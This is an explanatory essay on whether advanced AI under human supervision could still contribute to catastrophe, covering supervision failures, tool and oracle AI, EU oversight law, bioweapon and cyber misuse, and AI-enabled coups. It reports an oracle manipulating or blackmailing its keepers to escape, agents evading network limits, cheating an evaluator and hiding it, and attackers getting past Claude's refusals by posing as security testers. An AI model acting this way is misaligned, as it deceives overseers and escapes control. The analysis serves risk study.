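# Could advanced AI under human supervision still cause a catastrophe?

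## What the question asks and what supervision requires

Human supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person directs an AI system, or can review, change or stop what it does. A doctor supervises a diagnostic program when she reads its suggested diagnosis before treating a patient. An engineer supervises an automated power grid when he watches it and can switch it back to manual control. Laws and company policies rely heavily on such supervision, and many people think it is enough to make AI safe. They see a supervised machine as only a tool, which has no plans of its own and does what it is told. In their view, the user is at fault when something goes wrong, as a driver or a surgeon would be.

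That is about right for most machines. But with advanced AI, the person in charge may want to do harm, may rely entirely on the system for their understanding of the situation, or may have stopped paying attention. In each case a human directs the system or approves its work but doesn't prevent the harm. People disagree about whether such failures could end in a catastrophe and, if they did, how much the AI would have contributed.

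### Two positions

Those who think supervised AI could still bring about a catastrophe reason roughly as follows:

1. Supervision prevents a disaster only if the supervisor has the information, competence, time, independence, authority and intention needed to prevent it.
2. Supervisors often lack at least one of these.
3. AI raises the stakes when they do, because it lets people cause more harm, or cause it faster, than they otherwise could.
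4. So AI can contribute to a catastrophe while humans supervise it, and this prospect deserves special alarm.

The sceptics' reply runs like this:

1. Humans have caused wars, famines and massacres without AI.
2. When a human directs an AI system, that person's aims and the surrounding institutions decide whether disaster follows.
3. So AI under human direction adds little to a danger that exists anyway.
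4. So it deserves no special alarm, beyond the alarm that human conduct already deserves.

Neither side thinks that human supervision makes AI safe. A sceptic can grant that supervisors are often ignorant, hurried or wicked, since history is full of such people in charge. The two sides disagree about marginal risk, meaning the risk with AI minus the risk without it.

Both arguments also have a gap. Aims and institutions may decide whether somebody attempts a massacre, but the means available help determine how many people die. A nuclear warhead can kill far more people than a rifle, even though both are under their user's control. To conclude that AI adds little, the sceptic must also assume that the means AI supplies are not much better than the ones people already have. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true of some harms and false of others. Those who argue for alarm reason that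 AI deserves special alarm because it can contribute to a catastrophe, but the same is true of ordinary tools such as telephones. Justifying special alarm requires evidence about how often supervision fails and how large the resulting harm could be.

### Kinds of supervision

"Supervision" can mean three different arrangements. A person may approve each action before the system takes it, monitor a system that acts by itself with the power to stop it, or only set a goal and look at the results afterwards, if at all. An organisation using any of these arrangements can truthfully report that a human is in charge.

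Approval takes time and knowledge for each decision. If a system produces 960 recommendations during a reviewer's eight-hour shift, the reviewer has thirty seconds for each, without a break. Whether that is enough depends on what the recommendations are about. Monitoring takes less work but better timing, because the monitor has to notice trouble while it is still reversible. A stop button does little against an action that finishes within a second. Setting goals requires a person to specify in advance what would count as success, including all the side effects they would object to if they saw them.

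The number of actions under review also matters. If a million actions are proposed and one in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who catches 99% of the harmful ones will still let ten through. Ten wrongly approved orders for dangerous genetic material are far more serious than ten bad film recommendations. A second reviewer would cut the number sharply, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both read the same AI-written summary, they will tend to miss the same things.

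### Six conditions

Supervision is effective when the supervisor can and will prevent the harm. This requires six conditions, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How supervisors typically lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A true picture of what the system is doing and why | Over-reliance |
| Competence | The skill to tell a good output from a bad one | Tasks beyond their training; skills that fade without practice |
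| Time | Long enough to judge before the action takes effect | Speed, sheer volume, or a crisis |
| Independence | A judgment that the system has not secretly shaped | Hidden influence |
| Authority | The power to refuse or stop, at a bearable cost | Superiors who overrule them or punish delay |
| Intention | The wish to prevent the harm | Misuse |

Misuse is harm that happens because the person directing the system intends it, or intends the wrongful act that causes it. That person may be well informed, highly skilled and in no hurry, but does not wish to prevent the harm. Hidden influence is an effect of an AI system on a person's decision that the person does not notice and would object to if they did. A supervisor influenced in this way means well and may be thinking hard, but their judgment is no longer a separate check on the system. Over-reliance is trusting a system more than its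 accuracy in the task at hand warrants. Supervisors who stop checking lose information first, because they know only what the system reports to them, and over the years they can lose competence too.

It matters how supervision fails, because a remedy for one failure can worsen another. Better training helps a supervisor who trusts the machine too much, but it makes someone who is planning an attack more dangerous. Taking authority away from a malicious official may mean giving more of it to an automated system that nobody checks.

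Effective supervision needs all six conditions at once, so a supervisor who looks adequate on five can still fail on the sixth. If each condition held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of six). The real figure might well be higher, since failures cluster, and an office that is short of time is often short of information too. Not every lapse leads to harm, because usually the system has made no serious mistake and nobody is trying to exploit it.

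### Tool AI and oracle AI

The form of supervision that seems most likely to make AI safe is the strictest one, in which the system answers questions and does nothing else. Researchers argued about this in 2012. That May, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In the part of his essay reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

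Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described agents and tools as two sets of instructions that begin with the same step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Karnofsky argued that the remaining program does not "want" anything and that there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. Since practically all software could run this way, Karnofsky thought it should be the default picture of a future general AI.

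A related idea is the "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied it in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). The idea is appealing because a system with no access to networks or machinery cannot launch or buy anything, and its advice can have an effect only through the people who read it. Karnofsky distinguished the oracle from the tool. The oracle in these discussions was an agent with its own goals, confined by its keepers, whereas the tool had no goals to restrain.

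Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remained potentially dangerous, because its answers affect the world. A sufficiently capable oracle might persuade its keepers to release it, for example by feigning goodwill, bribing them or blackmailing them. An oracle could also fail without wanting to escape. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that an oracle's responses might steer its users towards easy and useless questions, and that a system can make its questions easier to answer by changing the part of the world they concern.

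Critics at the Singularity Institute also criticized the seemingly harmless step in which the tool describes its plan to the user. A plan from a superhuman planner may rest on billions of possibilities, and the program can show only a few, so it needs a rule for choosing them. If the rule is to give the user accurate beliefs or to satisfy the user, the program is choosing its words for their effect on a person, and this can go wrong without any malice. Some answers are also impossible to judge by reading them. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure a cancer, a doctor can approve it but cannot tell by reading it whether it is right. A laboratory could test it, but this takes time and money, and a hurried supervisor may skip the test.

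A reader's comment on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* makes the same point as a joke. A program works out how to achieve peace on earth and prompts the user to press Enter. The user approves the plan, and two years later the earth is peaceful and only the crickets are left.

Other readers objected that anyone who has a tool can turn it into an agent, and that people will want to because agents are faster. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of this objection. He answered that somebody who unleashes an agent to gain power is ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the right protection is security against such people. This may well be correct, but it is an odd reassurance, because it moves the danger from the machine to the human who directs it.

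The tool picture has proved a poor forecast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count autonomous operation among the abilities that have improved most, and developers now routinely build agents. The picture still has some value as a safety argument, since a program with no motive to deceive is better than one with such a motive. But it addresses only the machine's aims. A tool can give a wrong answer to someone who trusts it, or a right answer to someone who wants to kill people, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* grants that even a safe and successfully boxed system can be misused.

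### What the law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known attempt to write supervision into law. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or that police forces use to assess evidence. In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of such a system must supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

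- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

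Measured against the six conditions, Article 14 does much to meet those on information and competence, and it gives the overseer technical means to refuse. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does less for independence, because an overseer who is aware of a bias may still be influenced by it. It also sets no minimum time for a decision. Although the oversight is meant to cover foreseeable misuse, the drafters evidently assumed the overseer would be well-intentioned.

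None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Act does not cover purely military uses.

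Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared what they expect of people with what research shows people can do. The evidence suggested that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and override it in the wrong cases. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because having a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors onto a front-line worker. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

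The objection is strong against duties to understand, interpret and correct. It is weaker against a stop button, because a person doesn't need better judgment than the system's to halt it when it is plainly out of control, though someone still has to notice that it is. Green's evidence also comes largely from tools that give a score or recommendation on individual cases, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. It doesn't directly show how well people supervise systems that write long arguments or carry out long tasks. They may do worse with these systems because there is more to check, but that is a guess until someone measures it.

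### How bad, and through whose fault

The same lapse of supervision can lead to harms of very different sizes. A mass-casualty event kills hundreds or thousands of people, usually in one place. A global catastrophe kills or ruins people on a worldwide scale, though authors set different thresholds for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and counts everyone affected as well as those killed. One of its historical examples, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50 to 100 million people, or some 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive, and meets the threshold only because it made so many more ill. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity can never recover, either extinction or the permanent destruction of its long-term prospects, for instance under a totalitarian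 regime that nobody can ever remove.

People can easily confuse arguments about harms of different scales. Evidence that an AI system could help a murderer poison a town's water supply is weak evidence for a risk of extinction, and doubting that AI could end civilisation doesn't show that it couldn't help to kill ten thousand people.

Harms also differ in their causes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe separated misuse, accidents and structural harm. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers or users did not intend. Structural harm comes from how AI changes the situation people are in, and it can lead to disaster even if no machine malfunctions and no one means harm. Suppose two rival states each automate their missile warning systems because the other is doing so. Each step is understandable, but both governments end up with less time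 to think. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that talk of misuse and accidents draws attention to the last link in the causal chain, the attacker or the faulty program, and away from the pressures that led to it.

Later authors have kept the three-part division but changed the labels. Grey and Segerie write of misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, where "misalignment" means that an AI system pursues goals other than the ones people intended. Bengio and colleagues divide the field into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry. Hidden influence, for example, is misuse if a government tunes a chatbot to sway foreign ministers, but looks more like an accident if the chatbot flatters ministers because flattery earned high ratings in training. Similarly, over-reliance can be one nurse's mistake or the result of a hospital's decision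 to dismiss everyone who could have checked the machine.

Supervision can also fail because AI agents act against their instructions. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined how agents behaved in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. The panel found that agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also found that no human directed the individual steps. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson blame poor corporate oversight instead. The panel's own press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), accepts that the immediate lesson is that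 basic cybersecurity was neglected.

Here we set that danger aside, though it is serious, and assume that humans remain formally in charge, meaning that the systems do broadly what people tell them and somebody always has the power to say no. Any catastrophe then has to come through the people who direct the systems or those who are supposed to check them.

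## Misuse by individuals and small groups

Human supervision gives no protection when the supervisor is the attacker. Someone who uses an AI system to plan a mass poisoning may meet every condition for effective supervision except wanting to prevent the harm. A system that explains itself clearly and takes correction well is more useful to such a person.

Other people may still intervene. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. The company is then a second supervisor, with different aims from the user's. Suppliers can refuse to sell materials, and the police can make arrests. The danger depends largely on how much an attacker can do before one of them notices.

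The argument that AI makes such attackers more dangerous runs as follows:

1. Some individuals and small groups want to kill or ruin very large numbers of people.
2. Lack of skill has held most of them back.
3. AI supplies skill.
4. Safeguards on AI systems, and defences against attacks, will not fully make up for this.
5. So AI makes it more likely that such people will succeed.

The number of people who are both willing and able to cause mass harm is the number who want to, multiplied by the share of them who know how. Suppose a thousand people would release a deadly virus if they could, and one in two hundred of them knows how. That makes five people, and if AI doubles the share, it makes ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a modest gain in skill matters a good deal if many people want to cause mass harm and hardly at all if almost nobody does.

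The conclusion also doesn't settle how much harm a successful attack would do. A few attackers could hardly spread enough nerve agent to cause a global catastrophe, because it kills only people who are near it, whereas a contagious disease spreads by itself. That is why biological weapons get so much attention in this debate, even though small groups have killed far more people with guns and bombs than with pathogens.

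### Aum Shinrikyo

Much of the argument about intent and skill relies on the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). The sect had tens of thousands of followers, mainly in Japan and Russia, and some were trained scientists. Estimates of its wealth ran as high as a billion dollars.

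The sect had first tried biological weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a government. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect turned to violence after it failed to win influence through elections, and it opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990. Members made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and American military bases, but it was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained about the smell, but no people were harmed.

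Bleek concluded that repeated failure did not deter the sect, so at least one group has wanted mass murder badly enough to keep trying for years. The sect also had money, premises and time, but its biological efforts still failed, which suggests that it lacked something else.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study of the sect's weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). He and his colleagues drew on long interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Danzig's explanation, in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), was that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

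The number of others who share the sect's ambitions is harder to estimate. Bleek counted only one other known attempt outside a government to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who already had the necessary expertise. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after the Tokyo attack, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, no attack on the scale they feared had happened.

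The rarity of such attacks is consistent with both views. Sceptics take it as evidence that very few people want to carry them out, in which case AI adds little to the risk. Others reply that people did want to but couldn't, so the world has been protected by a difficulty that AI may now be reducing. The record alone cannot settle this, because it shows only how many people succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo supports the second reading, but it is a single, unusual case.

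### The barrier of hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that AI will not make such weapons much easier to build. Her argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to judge from the look of a dish whether the cells in it are healthy. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she examined past state programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the information and the experts was not enough. Success also depended on things nobody could buy, such as how well a programme organised its scientists and got them to learn from one another.

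If whole states with thousands of staff struggled with this, a few amateurs with a chatbot should struggle more. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily carry over to weapons, and that AI does not remove this obstacle because new tools create problems that require new expertise. History partly supports her argument. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new biological technique after another would put weapons within the reach of amateurs. Amateurs have managed crude ones, as in 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee sect grew salmonella and poisoned about 750 people in Oregon, none of whom died. But as far as anyone knows, no amateur has yet caused mass deaths with a biological weapon.

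Unlike those earlier techniques, AI can help someone who has no idea what to do next. A chatbot can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a DNA synthesis machine cannot do. AI may also weaken the organisational part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Secretive groups have trouble sharing know-how among their members, and one person working with an AI system would avoid that problem. That person would still need manual skill and a place to work.

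Richard Moulange goes further, arguing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that tacit knowledge is ceasing to be a barrier. In one of the interview's examples, AI designed the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of these viruses worked better than the best that researchers had previously found. This is strong evidence that AI can design living things, but trained scientists did the laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do.

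A review from the University of Cambridge takes a middle position. It describes exercises in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, helped with planning but gave no detailed instructions for making a weapon. It concludes that AI may not transform the risk, but could gradually reduce the skill needed to make a weapon as biology becomes more automated.

### A trial with 153 novices

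In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to test directly whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

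The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

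The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

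"No significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for the AI group.

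The detailed results cast some doubt on the idea that tacit knowledge is the barrier. People supposedly learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners with only the internet managed it, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The AI models did poorly on assembling DNA, a task that relies much more on written knowledge, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Novices rarely know enough to catch such errors, so over-reliance on AI can hinder an attacker just as it can an honest supervisor. This may not be very reassuring, because errors in written answers are the kind that better models could correct.

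Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. A real attack would be harder than the trial, because the attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention and then join all the steps together. But the newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived four days before the trial ended, and models have improved greatly since then. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists within two months. It cannot rule out that those of late 2026 would help beginners more, or that they would be more helpful to someone with a biology degree.

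Companies assess their newer models themselves. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. These ratings guide a company's precautions but do not measure how many novices would succeed with the model's help.

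### Cyberattacks

The argument about hands-on skill is much weaker for computer crime, because the attacker does everything at a keyboard and an AI system can do the same. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. According to Anthropic, the attackers used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The human operators chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage, stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each operation.

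The attackers supervised Claude closely, setting its goal, reviewing its progress and approving the important steps. Claude had been trained to refuse such work, but the attackers got around this by pretending to be a security firm running legitimate tests. Anthropic's own supervision worked better, though late, as the company noticed the activity, investigated it and closed the accounts. Claude occasionally invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, but a small gang could use the same method, because it needs far fewer skilled people than such a campaign used to.

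Tests since then show how quickly the necessary skill is becoming easier to obtain. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models can break into them without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute. The institute then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberate way in. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed.

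GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost at $168 and its typical time at 15.4 hours. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

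The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff might well have caught the intruder within those 15 hours.

Results on real software are also less complete. The security firm Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in actual products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Still, the institute thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many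 well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal.

Real-world harm has so far been smaller than these tests might suggest. At the start of November 2026, British officials saw software makers fixing flaws in record numbers but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of these attacks may have replaced ones that the same criminals would have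 carried out by hand, so the rise does not measure how much AI has added.

AI also helps people find flaws in order to fix them. In October 2026 security researchers auditing PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws. They told the project, which released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. If criminals had found the flaws first, they could have quietly used them against a large part of the web.

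In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) counts the PHP flaws among a run of disclosures that people were calling "Black October". Lambert saw reports that emergency responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working. This is a fair reading of one month, but defenders who find a flaw first can still lose their lead before the fix reaches users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that a freely available model could use security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to work out how to attack users. It did so for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

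### How long access limits last

The model in the Firefox experiment was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is an "open-weight" model, meaning the developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A "closed" model stays on its developer's computers. The difference matters for misuse because no company is in a position to watch the users of an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies in private, and that the developer cannot undo the release.

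Limiting access to a model can help defenders, as Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows. In April 2026 the company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build attacks from start to finish. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

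In July 2026 the AI Security Institute put the delay between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch's scale of cyber ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The delay appears to be shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

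With a lag of six to seven months, a company can control who uses a dangerous ability for about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model from another developer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy will be available around mid-2027, and its users will be able to remove any safeguards it has. That date is an extrapolation, and the AI Security Institute is unsure whether the lag will change. Some attackers aren't waiting, because they can already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, according to Britain's cyber agency.

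Half a year is useful if software makers use it to fix flaws. They can use the best closed models to find flaws in their products and send out fixes, and by the time open-weight models catch up, defenders should have better models. Those who do not install the fixes would remain exposed, which in practice includes many hospitals and small firms with old equipment.

The same delay would help less in biology, because protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than patching software. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took most of a year from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first authorisation, and giving them to most of the world took far longer. The delay in biology may also be longer or shorter than in cyber, since the institute warns that its cyber results support no inference about other abilities.

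## Misuse by leaders and officials

Few people want to release a deadly virus, but many want more power, and some of them already run governments, armies or AI companies. Because they lawfully supervise AI systems, they don't need to steal one or trick it into helping. If one of them uses AI to seize control of a country, the system may follow its instructions perfectly, with a human in charge at every step.

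Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with very advanced AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes they do.
3. AI that outperforms human experts could take over their jobs, and its makers could build it to obey one person.
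4. Existing rules and technical safeguards would not reliably prevent this.
5. So advanced AI makes it easier for a few people, or even one, to take over a country, including an established democracy.

"Coup" here means either a military coup, in which officers take over by force or the threat of it, or an executive coup, in which a head of government removes the checks on his own power one after another, as Davidson thinks happened in Venezuela. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies. The argument concerns AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. Of the abilities Forethought lists, hacking has visibly advanced the most since then.

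A coup in one country is not by itself a global catastrophe. Forethought fears it could lead to one because a ruler who needs no human help could discard even the allies who brought him to power and leave AI systems to enforce his wishes indefinitely. If his country led the world in AI, he might come to dominate other countries too. A regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, but this outcome is much more speculative than the rest because it requires a lead that no rival ever closes.

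### Do people refuse?

On 18 August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, surrounded by a crowd. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, who were supposed to storm the building, balked. Some tank crews switched to Yeltsin's side, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. A force that obeyed every order could probably have taken the building.

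Leipzig, in East Germany, is a less straightforward case. About 70,000 people marched there against the communist government on 9 October 1989. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many people expected a massacre. But some militiamen had failed to report for duty, three local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm, and the acting party chief, who could not get clear instructions from Berlin, held his forces back. Officials never gave an order to shoot, because they were reluctant to or doubted that their men would obey, so the check worked before anyone had to refuse.

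Four months earlier, the Chinese government had faced a similar choice in Beijing. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. His superiors removed him and later imprisoned him. Other commanders led the army into the city, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. States have found enough people willing to carry out far larger massacres.

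Refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard. A ruler can replace one general who says no, so stopping him takes many refusals at once, or the fear of them. But even a refusal that fails can alert others. Forethought mentions the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey. The next official in line obeyed, but the resignations caused an uproar that helped end Nixon's presidency.

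This history also suggests that obedient robots would help a president whose soldiers would side with the constitution far more than a dictator who already has hand-picked, obedient troops. Davidson thinks an AI-enabled executive coup is most likely in China and Russia, because their leaders start from such a strong position, but AI may well add more risk in democracies.

### Open and secret loyalty

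A leader can remove the check most directly by replacing people with AI that puts the leader's orders first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government threatened by a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, although perhaps nobody was planning a coup when the government bought them.

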